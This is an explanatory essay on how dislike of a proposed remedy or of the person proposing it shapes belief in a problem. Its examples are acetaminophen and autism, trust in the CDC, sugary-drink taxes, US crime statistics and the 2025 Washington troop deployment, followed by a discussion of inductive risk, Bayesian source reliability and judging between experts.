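The clips were also real speeches, so they differed in more than the speaker. Trump claimed credit for the vaccines and criticised Biden's administration, which probably pleased a Republican audience in itself. Having both men read the same script would isolate the effect of the messenger, but Trump's actual speech is a better guide to what he could have achieved by giving more speeches like it.

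### A warning about Tylenol

In most of these studies, conservatives doubted a message that liberals trusted. The roles reversed on 22 September 2025, when President Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., linked autism to the use during pregnancy of acetaminophen (paracetamol), the painkiller in Tylenol. Trump told pregnant women to avoid it. The Food and Drug Administration was more careful, writing to doctors the same day that studies had described an association but that nobody had established a causal relationship.

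Some evidence supported the warning. In August 2025, Diddier Prada and colleagues had reviewed 46 studies and concluded that the research was consistent with a link between the drug and disorders of brain development. But women who take a painkiller in pregnancy differ from those who do not. They may have had fevers, infections or migraines, and some of these conditions, or the genes behind them, could affect the child.

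Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to address this problem in 2024 with records of nearly 2.5 million children born in Sweden. Across all the children, those whose mothers had used acetaminophen during pregnancy were about 5 per cent more likely to have an autism diagnosis. The difference disappeared when they compared siblings whose mother had used it in one pregnancy but not in another. Siblings share a mother, a home and many genes, so comparing them removes many other possible causes of a difference in diagnoses. A review in a *Lancet* journal in January 2026 also found no link when it relied on sibling comparisons. The evidence is strongly against a large effect, though such studies cannot rule out a tiny one.

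The health research organisation KFF polled Americans shortly after the announcement. About a third thought it was definitely or probably true that taking Tylenol in pregnancy raises the risk of autism. A little over half of Republicans thought so, while around six in ten Democrats called the claim definitely false.

The Democrats may simply have been right, so their answers do not necessarily show proponent aversion. Some will have heard doctors' organisations reject the claim, and people can trust an obstetrician over a politician without disliking the politician. The Democrats' choice of "definitely" is more suspicious, since few of them can have read the Swedish study, and a more cautious reader of it might have chosen "probably". Republicans probably relied at least as much on who made the claim. Dislike of the remedy could also have influenced Democrats, because the advice asked pregnant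 women to put up with pain.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by showing people a summary of Prada's review attributed to Kennedy, to the review's researchers or to nobody. If Democrats found the link less likely with Kennedy's name attached, his name would have lowered their belief in the problem. Whether his name should have lowered it depends on his record.

### Trust in the health agencies

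Americans' trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, changed over the same period. In a survey from the first year of the pandemic that Stroebe and colleagues cite, 76 per cent of liberals and 51 per cent of conservatives said the CDC and other public health experts got the facts right almost all the time.

KFF has since asked people whether they trust the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. In 2023, nearly nine in ten Democrats and about four in ten Republicans did. By September 2025 the share of Democrats had fallen below two-thirds, and it fell further in the following months. The share of Republicans changed much less, so the gap between the parties narrowed mainly because Democrats lost trust in the agency.

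Kennedy had taken charge of the department that oversees the CDC. In June 2025 he dismissed all the members of the agency's vaccine advisory committee, and in August the administration removed the CDC's director. Democrats could have been reacting to Kennedy himself, to these decisions or to the advice that followed. Someone who stops trusting an agency after it replaces its experts may be judging its reliability. Rejecting the same advice from the same experts because Kennedy had appointed their boss would be closer to Martin's dislike of Vickers. Polls that measure only trust cannot distinguish between these reactions.

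Republicans' trust did not rise much, even though a Republican administration now ran the agency. This suggests that suspicion of an institution can continue after the people who caused it have left, at least for the first year.

### Taxes on sugary drinks

In arguments over sugary drinks, doubts about a remedy are hard to separate from doubts about the problem. Someone who opposes a tax on the drinks may also doubt that they cause obesity, and either opinion could have come first.

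The evidence that sugary drinks cause weight gain is fairly good. *Political and public acceptability of a sugar-sweetened beverages tax* (Eykelenboom, van Stralen and colleagues, 2019) cites trials in which adults who added sugary drinks to their diet gained about a kilogram, and children who drank fewer of them gained less weight. The case for taxing the drinks relies more on modelling studies, in which a 20 per cent tax reduces the prevalence of overweight and obesity by about 3 per cent. A person could accept the trial results and still reasonably think the tax would do too little to be worthwhile.

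Eykelenboom's team reviewed 40 studies of what the public and politicians thought of taxes on sugary drinks. On average, 42 per cent of the public supported a tax, and 39 per cent supported one as a way to reduce obesity. Support reached 66 per cent when the question specified that the revenue would go to health programmes. Opponents' reasons included doubts that the tax would work and mistrust of industry, government and public health experts. Mistrust could weaken or strengthen the belief that the drinks are harmful, depending on whether people doubt the health ministry's warnings because they suspect it of wanting money, or doubt the drinks companies' reassurances.

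There is experimental evidence that believing a policy works can increase support for it. Reynolds, Archer and colleagues (2019), in *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption*, asked 7,058 people in England about policies to reduce drinking, smoking and snacking. The policy was acceptable to 60 per cent of people who read only about the policy itself, 63 per cent of those also told that research showed it would work, and 65 per cent of those told that it would cut the behaviour by 10 per cent. The increase in support from giving evidence was statistically significant, but adding the number made no clear difference.

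This concerns belief in the remedy, but belief in the problem could plausibly work the same way. Someone who learns that sugary drinks cause weight gain has a new reason to support taxing them. Solution aversion would work in reverse, with dislike of the tax leading someone to doubt that the drinks cause weight gain.

Reynolds's design came close to testing solution aversion. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about a corner-shop ban, smaller packets, graphic warning labels or higher prices. When people were shown no evidence that the policy worked, support for the snack policies ranged from 33 per cent for the ban to 71 per cent for the labels. The survey asked whether the policy would reduce snacking and help to solve the country's problem with it, but not how much harm snacks do. That question would have shown whether people who read about the ban thought the harm was smaller.

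Researchers could test for solution aversion by giving everyone the same account of trials on sugary drinks, then proposing a tax to some readers and free drinking water in schools to others. They could then ask both groups how much weight an adult would gain from drinking a can a day. If people who read about the tax gave lower estimates, the proposed remedy would have affected their belief in the problem.

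Most of the overlap between opposing the tax and doubting the harm may not come from either view causing the other. People who drink several cans a day would pay more of the tax, and accepting the harm would mean admitting that their habit was bad for them. They would have reasons to reject both even if nobody had ever linked the two.

Heavy players of violent video games show something similar. In two preregistered experiments with 1,576 people, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2025), in *When the Shot Backfires*, gave participants summaries of research that did or did not link such games to aggression. People who rarely played changed their beliefs to match what they had read. Frequent players still believed that the games do not increase aggression, and after reading that they do, the most frequent players moved towards believing that the games reduce it. The summaries described a problem but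 no remedy, though players may well have thought of bans or age limits. Kunda's heavy coffee drinkers also resisted the news about caffeine when no tax was at stake.

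## Crime statistics

The United States has two official measures of crime, which have sometimes moved in opposite directions. Someone who dislikes a crime policy, or the politician behind it, can therefore often find a credible statistic that casts doubt on the problem.

### Two official counts

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) adds up the crimes that police forces record. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, another part of the Justice Department, runs the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a sample of about 240,000 people a year whether anyone has attacked or stolen from them and whether they told the police.

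The latest police figures come from the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), and the latest survey figures come from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*.

| Crime in 2025 | Police reports | Victim survey |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violence | 3.3 per 1,000 people, down 10% | 7.4 per 1,000 people aged 12 or over, down 25% |
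| Property crime | 15.3 per 1,000 people, down 13% | 111.2 per 1,000 households, down 19% |
| Murder | 4.1 per 100,000 people, down 18.5% | Not covered |

The survey finds more violence mainly because many victims never call the police. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, police heard about 73 per cent of robberies but only 24 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. But the survey misses murder, because it relies on interviews with victims, and it leaves out young children, homeless people and shops.

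Both measures fell sharply in 2025, but a reader who wanted to doubt the decline could still find figures to cite. EconoTimes' *U.S. Serious Violent Victimization Rate Fell 25% in 2025* (2026) reported that the survey's broader rate, which includes minor assaults, did not change significantly. The survey also shows an apparent rise of almost a third in serious violent crime, from 5.6 per 1,000 people in 2021 to 7.4 in 2025, but these figures aren't comparable because the bureau redesigned the survey in between. The crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026) notes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the new version picks up far more crime.

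Readers had more figures to choose from a few years earlier. Remrey and Tinney (2026) compare the two series in *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*, using the older survey throughout.

| Serious violent crimes per 1,000 people | Victim survey | Police reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| 2020 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 2021 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 2022 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 8.9 | 3.7 |

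In 2020 the survey showed violence falling by almost a quarter, while the FBI's murder rate rose from 5.0 to 6.6 per 100,000. In 2022 the survey rate rose by 75 per cent and the police rate hardly moved. The rate of crimes that victims said they had reported also rose, from 2.9 to 4.7, so victims' reluctance to call the police does not explain the jump. Sampling error explains some of it, and the pandemic's disruption of interviews and police records may also have contributed.

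A critic of President Joe Biden could therefore cite the survey for 2022, and a supporter could cite the police figures. Both would be using real data, and each would have the kind of defensible case that Kunda described.

### When the presidency changes hands

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1989 whether there is more crime in the country than a year earlier. In all but three of 32 polls, a majority said yes, according to Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions*, although crime was falling for most of that time.

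Whether people say crime is rising also depends on who is president. The Marshall Project's *Are Americans Worried About Crime?* (2025) reports that Republicans were more likely to think crime was rising under Barack Obama and Biden than under George W. Bush and Donald Trump, while Democrats showed the reverse pattern. The president's own party was more pessimistic about crime than the other party in only 5 of the last 32 years that Gallup surveyed, according to Asher's *Americans' Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (2026).

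| Share who said crime had risen in the past year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (Biden) | 90% | 58% |
| 2024 (Biden) | 90% | 29% |
| 2026 (Trump) | 35% | 45% |

Between 2024 and 2026 the share of Republicans who said crime was rising fell by 55 points, while the share of Democrats who said so rose by 16. Crime fell throughout, so Republicans' answers became more accurate and Democrats' less so. In October 2025, nine months into Trump's second term, the Republican share had dropped by 36 points but was still above the Democratic share. Deseret News (2025) reported this as an exception to the usual pattern.

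The table also shows that the share of Democrats who thought crime was rising halved between 2023 and 2024. A change of president cannot explain this, because Biden was in office both times. Crime was falling, and many Democrats may have noticed. But Trump was campaigning on the claim that crime was out of control, and some Democrats may have rejected the claim because he made it. That would be proponent aversion, even if it led them to a correct belief.

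Proponent aversion doesn't explain most of the long-run pattern, because it lowers belief in a problem, whereas having the other party in the White House raises people's belief that crime is getting worse. They seem to be blaming the president, and wanting to blame him gives them a motive to find a problem. Dislike of a president can therefore lead people to doubt a problem he warns about or to believe in one they can blame on him.

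### Dislike, news or cheering

Lopez and Graham (2026) tried to separate the influences on these answers in *Perception and Reality*, a report for the Council on Criminal Justice, a Washington think tank. They analysed about 7,500 responses to Gallup's polls from 2009 to 2021, accounting for local crime rates, people's own experience of crime and their economic outlook.

People who approved of the president had 55 per cent lower odds of saying that national crime had risen. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. If 70 per cent of the president's critics said crime was up, their odds would be 70 to 30, or 2.33. His supporters' odds would be 55 per cent lower, or 1.05, which means about 51 per cent of them would say so.

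Once the analysis included economic attitudes, Republicans and Democrats no longer differed significantly. Party may still matter. Americans' approval of a president follows party closely, so party adds little to an analysis that already includes approval. Lopez and Graham also warn that people may approve of the president because they think crime is down, rather than the reverse.

The news is another possible cause. Few people have direct knowledge of national crime, so they rely on what they read and watch, but they can check for themselves what crime is like in their own area. In the October 2025 poll, 65 per cent of Republicans and 37 per cent of Democrats, including people who leaned towards each party, called national crime extremely or very serious. Only 11 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats said the same of local crime. Gallup concludes that personal experience leaves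 less room for partisan judgements, which fits the general finding that motivated reasoning is most common where information is ambiguous.

The party gap sometimes remains when people are asked about local crime. The Marshall Project found in 25 years of Gallup data that people, especially Republicans, were less afraid to walk alone at night and less likely to think local crime was up when their party held the presidency. Answers about how serious local crime is may be steadier than answers about whether it is growing.

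Respondents may also say things they do not believe. John Roman, a crime researcher at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, told The Marshall Project that a growing number of people answer crime questions in a way that signals support for their party. For example, a Republican who told Gallup in 2024 that crime was up may have meant only that he wanted Biden out of office.

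In experiments that John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues published in 2015, small payments for correct answers substantially narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics and the economy. If crime questions work the same way, part of the 61-point party gap on Gallup's question in 2024 came from people cheering for their party rather than saying what they believed. But cheering would have to be extremely common to account for all of a gap that wide.

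### Troops in Washington

On 11 August 2025 Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, DC, took control of the city's police for 30 days and sent in the National Guard, a military reserve force. He later ordered Guard deployments to other cities, including Memphis, Chicago and Portland. Tennessee's Republican governor welcomed the troops, while the Democratic governors of Illinois and Oregon challenged the deployments in court.

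The city's police reported that violent crime fell 35 per cent in 2024, and that in 2025, up to August, it was 26 per cent lower than in the same period of 2024. The FBI's figures for 2024 showed a drop of only about 9 per cent, partly because the FBI counts serious assaults that the city's tally leaves out.

Trump's supporters could reply that crime was falling from a high level. Washington had 187 homicides in 2024, down from 274 the year before, but the 2024 rate was still about 27 per 100,000 residents, roughly five times the national rate. "Crime is falling" and "crime is a serious problem" were both defensible, and each side tended to use the description that suited its view of the troops.

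Trump also said the falling figures were fake. The police had suspended a district commander that spring over allegations that he had altered crime data, and the police union accused supervisors of pressing officers to record serious crimes as lesser ones. The Justice Department and the Republican-led House Oversight Committee opened investigations soon after the takeover.

Both inquiries reported in December 2025. Jeanine Pirro, the federal prosecutor for Washington and a Trump appointee, said her office had reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and found that a significant number had been misclassified in ways that made crime look lower. She did not think the conduct justified criminal charges. The committee's Republican majority, which had interviewed senior police commanders, accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressuring commanders to keep the numbers down. Smith, who had already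 announced she was leaving, denied manipulating the data.

These findings give people a good reason to doubt the 35 per cent figure, but a weaker reason to believe that crime was rising. A supervisor can record a serious assault as a minor one but cannot easily disguise a killing that way, and homicides fell by almost a third in 2024. The inquiries were also run by political allies of Trump, who had called the figures fake, so a Democrat who distrusted him had reason to be cautious about the findings.

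By the following summer the parties had switched positions. In August 2026 Trump announced the FBI's figures for 2025 himself and claimed credit for the fall, according to ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026). The FBI had also departed from its usual practice by publishing provisional figures for the first half of 2026, a few months before the midterm elections. In the FBI's summary, its director, another Trump appointee, praised the bureau's work to "crush violent crime."

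A Democrat could easily distrust those numbers because of who presented them, and 45 per cent of Democrats told Gallup in November that crime had risen. But distrust of the FBI's leadership is a poor reason to think crime rose, because other evidence supports the numbers. The victim survey comes from the same department as the FBI but does not depend on police records. The Council on Criminal Justice, which is independent of the government, found that homicides in the cities it tracks fell 18 per cent in the first half of 2026.

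Whether Trump caused the fall in crime is a separate question, because it concerns the remedy. Adam Gelb, who heads the council, told the Associated Press that crime was dropping in cities with very different leaders and policies, and warned against crediting anyone yet.

### What the polls can't separate

The Associated Press and NORC's *Most say crime is a major problem in America's cities* (2025) reports a poll taken in August 2025, the month of the takeover. Two-thirds of Americans considered crime a major problem in the country, and eight in ten considered it one in large cities. Fifty-five per cent thought it acceptable for the military and the Guard to help local police, but only a third supported federal control of city police departments. Many people therefore saw crime as a major problem, and even accepted the use of troops, without supporting the takeover.

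Republicans and Democrats disagreed much more about deploying the National Guard than about how serious crime was. In one poll that The Marshall Project cites, around 80 per cent of Republicans and 5 per cent of Democrats favoured the deployments. The parties differed by 28 points on whether national crime was very serious. Among Republicans, 95 per cent of those who relied mainly on Fox News or other conservative outlets supported the deployments, compared with 70 per cent of the rest, though people who already liked Trump probably chose those outlets.

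Lydia Saad, who directs Gallup's research on American society, told The Marshall Project that opinion on the deployments was "almost like a referendum on Trump." That is one plausible reading of the 75-point gap, but Democrats also had objections to soldiers policing American streets that would apply under any president.

If some Democrats played down crime in Washington that August, they may have done so because they disliked the troops (solution aversion), because they disliked Trump (proponent aversion), or because they had read the police figures and believed them. Republicans who thought the city was in crisis had matching reasons, including solution attraction, since a crisis would justify a policy that most of them liked.

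The polls cannot be used to separate solution aversion from proponent aversion because Trump both declared the emergency and sent the troops. Pollsters could not ask Washingtonians about a Guard deployment ordered by a Democratic president, or about an emergency that Trump had answered with street lights and drug treatment.

In March 2024 Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, sent 750 members of the National Guard into the subway after several violent attacks, although the police said that subway crime was falling. A researcher could ask whether Democrats took crime in the subway more seriously than crime in Washington a year later. But the remedies differed as well as the politicians, because Hochul's troops mainly helped with bag searches and she did not take over another government's police, as Trump did in Washington.

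A survey experiment about an unnamed city would better separate solution aversion from proponent aversion. Everyone would read the same crime figures, but the official proposing a remedy would be either a Republican or a Democrat, and the remedy would be either soldiers or more detectives. Naming Washington would spoil the experiment, because nearly every reader would already know who sent the soldiers.

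Later polls have the same difficulty. *Washington, D.C., New York Reach New Highs in Perceived Safety* (Saad, 2026) reports that more Americans rated Washington safe in late 2026 than at any time since 1990. People may have noticed that crime had fallen, or Republicans may have rated the city safer because their president said he had rescued it. New York also reached a new high without a federal takeover, which suggests that at least some of the rise in perceived safety had other causes.

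How safe people think other cities are has little to do with those cities' crime records. Asher found that five of the six cities Americans considered least safe were on course for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years. He also found that views of how safe particular cities were differed enormously by party, which was largely not the case 20 years earlier.

### Reading a table about guns

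Even when people cannot choose which statistics to look at, they can misread the ones they dislike. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, circulated in 2013 and published in 2017. They gave about 1,100 American adults a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. For some participants the table was about whether a skin cream cured a rash, and for others it was about whether crime rose or fell after cities banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

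| | Crime decreased | Crime increased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

Crime increased in 75 of the 298 cities with a ban, or 25 per cent, and in 21 of the 128 without one, or 16 per cent, so cities with the ban did worse. The groups differ in size, so the comparison has to use proportions. The ban looks successful at first glance because the largest number in the table is 223, the number of cities with a ban where crime decreased. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the ban look harmful at first glance and helpful when the proportions are compared.

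Most people got the skin cream table wrong. Those who had scored well on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers) did better, and politics made no difference. With the gun table, liberals did better when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when it was that the ban increased crime.

More surprisingly, the most numerate participants were the most divided. Among them, people whose politics fit the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics conflicted with it. Among the least numerate, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and his colleagues argued that numerate people use their skill selectively, accepting a first impression they like and doing the division when they don't like it. Ditto and Lopez's participants behaved similarly when they kept watching a test strip that seemed to show bad news.

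The result attracted a lot of attention because it suggests that better education in statistics could make political arguments worse. But only about half the participants saw a gun table, and the finding depends on how people's politics, their numeracy and the version of the table they saw interact, which is hard to measure with a small sample.

Replications have given more support to the effect of politics on how people read the tables than to the extra division among numerate people. Emil Persson and colleagues did not reproduce that extra division in a preregistered replication published in 2021. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with a large, nationally representative American sample and tables on five contentious issues. Their participants read a table more accurately when its result suited their politics, even after the researchers accounted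 for prior beliefs. But numerate participants were more accurate whether the result suited them or not.

After an early attempt to reproduce the original result failed, Kahan and Peters wrote in 2017 that rumours of its nonreplication were "greatly exaggerated" and reported a successful replication of their own. Later evidence weighs against them on numeracy, since Stagnaro's sample was larger and more representative than the original, but the simpler effect of politics has held up better.

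The gun tables all concern whether a ban works, so a conservative who misreads one has made a mistake about a remedy. The experiment did not test whether people also misread a plain count of crimes because they dislike a proposed response to crime. A count is easier to read than a table of proportions, so honest mistakes are less likely, but people can just as easily dispute how the police counted the crimes.

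## When such doubt is reasonable

An experiment can show that a remedy or a speaker changed what people believe about a problem without showing that they were wrong to change their minds. A resident who trusts the fire chief's burglary figures more than Councillor Vickers's may be prejudiced, or may know from experience that the chief is more reliable.

### Cameras are not evidence

Joan doubts that burglary is rising because she hates the thought of a camera outside her window. Whether burglars broke into more houses last year does not depend on whether cameras are pleasant, so her dislike of cameras is not evidence against the rise. Logic textbooks call this mistake an appeal to consequences. People who have always wanted cameras make the same mistake if they decide for that reason that burglary must be rising.

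The argument works only if the problem can be described without the remedy, and some descriptions already include the remedy. "We need more police" sounds like a description of crime, but accepting it means accepting a remedy. Joan can reject "this town is short of cameras" and still believe that all the burglaries happened. Trump's declaration of a crime emergency in Washington was partly a claim of this kind, because the law governing the city lets the president take control of its police in an emergency. A Democrat could deny that there was an emergency and still accept the official homicide count.

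Forecasts are another exception, but here the reasonable effect of a remedy is the opposite of solution aversion. People are more likely to adopt a remedy they like, so a popular remedy is a reason to expect less of the problem in future. A Republican who read that America could get rich from green technology might sensibly have lowered his forecast of warming. In Campbell and Kay's Study 2, Republicans instead accepted the forecast more readily when they read about green technology.

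A remedy can also be evidence about the person who proposes it. If Vickers owns shares in the camera company, he benefits from alarm about burglary, so his word on it is weaker evidence. But a resident who loves cameras has the same reason to doubt him, so Joan's dislike of them gives her no extra reason. The doubt also applies only to claims that rest on Vickers's word, and the police counted the burglaries.

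The idea that belief should follow evidence also has critics. Someone who would lose his friends by accepting climate science may benefit from rejecting it. Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* lists the rationality of such reasoning as an unsettled question. But a bribe could also make a belief useful without being evidence that the belief is true.

### How sure is sure enough

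Joan's dislike of cameras is a good reason to want more certainty before the council buys them. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can completely verify a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be." People should want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

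Suppose that burglary, if it is rising, will cost the town 100, and that a remedy would prevent the whole loss. If a resident's credence that burglary is rising (her degree of belief, expressed as a probability) is 0.5, the remedy saves 50 on average, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. More generally, the remedy is worth buying when her credence is higher than its cost divided by the loss.

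| Remedy | Cost | Worth buying above a credence of | Average gain at a credence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks | 20 | 0.2 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Cameras | 60 | 0.6 | 50 − 60 = −10 |

A resident whose credence that the problem exists is 0.5 can consistently vote for the locks and against the cameras, but her credence should be the same in both cases. If it falls to 0.4 when the council proposes cameras instead of locks, and she has learned nothing else, she is showing solution aversion.

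Doubts about how well a remedy works also affect whether it is worth buying. If burglary would cause a loss of 100 and cameras costing 60 would prevent only half of it, they would save at most 50, so buying them would be a mistake even for someone certain that burglary was rising.

An expensive remedy also justifies looking harder for evidence. Suppose an audit could establish whether burglary was rising. The resident would gain 30 on average by buying the locks without an audit, but 40 on average if she had one, because she would buy them only if burglary was rising and so have an even chance of gaining 80. The audit is therefore worth 10 to her. She would refuse the more expensive cameras without an audit and gain nothing, but with one she would have an even chance of gaining 40, so the audit would be worth 20.

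By this reasoning, Sunstein's patient is right to want a second opinion before a year of gruelling treatment but not before taking a pill. It also excuses some of what looks like motivated scepticism, because people who ask more questions about bad news may have more at stake in the decision that follows. It doesn't excuse consulting only auditors who are likely to say that burglary rates are flat, or stopping as soon as one of them says so.

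Some of the evidence for solution aversion may have a similar explanation. If some Republicans in Study 2 took "agree" to mean "sure enough to act on it", they could have been equally confident in the claim whichever remedy they read about, but required more confidence before agreeing when they thought the remedy was more costly. Asking participants for a probability instead of agreement would help to rule this out.

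One objection to Rudner is that scientists can avoid the issue by reporting probabilities and leaving the decisions to others. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.5, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey disagreed in 1956, and he seems to have been right that believing something to degree 0.5 is different from accepting a statement about that degree. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. For example, an adviser choosing between "likely" and "very likely" needs to consider which error would be worse.

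Values can also enter before anyone states a probability. Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes how philosophers tried to keep values out of the stage at which scientists justify their conclusions. Her best-known counterexample, from a 2000 paper, concerns rats exposed to the pollutant dioxin. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as cancerous risks needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks leaving people exposed.

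Douglas argued in a 2009 book that people may use their values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a substitute for evidence. By that rule, Joan may demand better figures before she pays for cameras, but she may not treat the cameras as a sign that the figures are wrong.

### What a speaker's word is worth

Martin doubts the figures because Vickers read them out, and his doubt is easier to defend than Joan's. How much a report should change a listener's mind depends on how reliable its source is, and Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives the amount.

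If burglary is rising in 300 of 1,000 towns like this one, a resident's credence that it is rising in his town should be 0.30 before anyone speaks. A careful official raises the alarm in 90 per cent of the towns where burglary is rising, which is 270 towns, and mistakenly raises it in 30 per cent of the other 700, which is 210. Of these 480 alarms, 270 are correct, so a resident who hears one should raise his credence to 270/480, or about 0.56.

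The same calculation is quicker with odds, which *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) uses. The odds that burglary is rising start at 3 to 7. The listener multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, so the odds become 9 to 7, which is again a probability of 0.56. A ratio above 1 raises belief, a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

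| Source | Raises the alarm if burglary is rising | Raises the alarm if it is not | Credence after the alarm, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 30% | 0.56 |
| Excitable | 90% | 60% | 0.39 |
| Raises the alarm either way | 90% | 90% | 0.30 |
| Speaks mostly when wrong | 30% | 90% | 0.13 |

If Martin thinks that Vickers would announce a crime wave whatever the figures were, Vickers's announcement should leave his probability at 0.30, although the same words from a careful fire chief would have raised it to 0.56. That difference meets the definition of proponent aversion, but it is reasonable provided Martin is right about Vickers. His opinion may come from watching Vickers misreport figures for ten years, or just from disliking the man's voice. Bayes' rule takes that opinion as given, so it cannot show whether the opinion is fair.

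The rule also explains why people tend to believe those who speak against their own interests. Suppose Vickers would raise the alarm 99 per cent of the time if burglary were rising and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. His alarm should raise a listener's credence that burglary is rising only from 0.30 to 0.32. But if he announced that there was no rise, that credence should fall from 0.30 to about 0.04. The same reasoning may apply to Republican politicians who defend climate science.

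### When a warning should lower belief

Backlash is harder to justify, because an endorsement should lower belief in a claim only if the source is more likely to endorse the claim when it is false than when it is true. For the Democrats' endorsement alone to justify the backlash in Merkley and Stecula's experiment, Republicans would have had to think Democrats were more likely to endorse climate science if it was wrong. Republicans may well think that Democrats would endorse it either way, but that would only give them a reason to ignore the endorsement.

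A few people do seem to hold the stronger opinion. *Rational Irrationality* describes an experiment that gave Australians and Americans information about the scientific consensus on global warming. Among Americans who strongly supported free markets, the information lowered acceptance of human-caused warming. The researchers then fitted the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which beliefs depend on which, with probabilities attached. In the fitted network, the fall came from active distrust of climate scientists among a small number of conservatives. Their response was consistent with their distrust, but the distrust is very hard to defend, because they would need some reason to think that scientists are especially likely to announce a consensus on warming when there is no warming.

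Some apparent backlash may be people withdrawing trust they gave earlier. Suppose Martin hears from the fire chief that burglary is rising and raises his credence in this from 0.30 to 0.56. At the meeting Vickers says the same thing, and Martin learns that the chief had copied the claim from one of Vickers's leaflets. He should go back to 0.30. A pollster who interviewed him before and after the meeting would correctly conclude that Vickers's speech had lowered his belief, but it had only returned to its original level. Republicans who once trusted climate scientists and later came to see them as allies of the Democrats may have reasoned like this. If so, they were mistaken about where the scientists got their findings.

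A weak argument can also be a reason to believe a claim less. If Vickers had figures for the whole year but read out only those for August, a listener could infer that the other months were less alarming.

Outright backlash appears to be rare. Guess and Coppock (2020) found no sign of it in three large survey experiments that gave people information against their existing views. In *The Fairest Test*, a political scientist describes using a language model to write counterarguments aimed at whatever each participant cared about most. Ordinary counterarguments made people less certain, and only vitriolic ones backfired. Insults are no evidence that the speaker is wrong, so that backfire seems to come more from anger than from reasoning.

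### Choosing between experts

Because so much depends on people's opinion of the source, it matters how they form it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record.

Suppose two statisticians disagree about whether the rise in the town's burglaries, from 212 to 250, is real or noise. Both positions are reasonable, because if burglaries happen independently of one another, chance would produce a change at least that large about one time in thirteen. Joan cannot check their formulas, but she can notice if one of them answers every point and the other never replies. Goldman considers this a fair but fallible sign that the one who answers knows more, since a well-coached speaker can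 sound better informed than he is.

Counting how many people agree can mislead, because some of them may only be repeating others. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add nothing to his word. Goldman calls someone a non-discriminating reflector if he is just as likely to repeat another person's claim when it is false as when it is true. In the burglary example, two careful officials who reach the same conclusion independently should raise credence from 0.30 to 0.79. If one of them is only repeating the other, credence should rise only to 0.56. So it makes sense to ask how climate scientists came to agree. They have used different instruments, in different countries, and they have professional reasons to catch one another's mistakes.

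Interests matter because they can distort even sincere opinions. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have paid to study only their more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove bias. But a conclusion that a source nearly always reaches carries little information, so a reader who knows these figures should give less weight to another favourable study from a drug company.

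A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect. Goldman notes that a field might exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, in which case agreement among its members would be weaker evidence. Conservatives who suspect climate scientists of this are raising a legitimate question. To answer it, they need signs that the findings were wrong, which the scientists' voting habits don't provide.

Goldman thought that a record of past success might be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert, and that people with no expertise can judge such a record. In 2000, hardly anyone could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but on the day everyone there will be able to see. An astronomer who is right about many eclipses earns the trust of people who could not have done the calculations. Similarly, if Vickers warned last year of a wave of car thefts, the town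 now knows whether it happened.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether such methods reliably give people better justified beliefs. If they don't, Joan may do best to remain unsure while the two statisticians disagree.

### Blaming the messenger

Two traditional fallacies are relevant to Martin. The ad hominem fallacy is rejecting an argument because of a fault in the person who makes it. The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether it is true.

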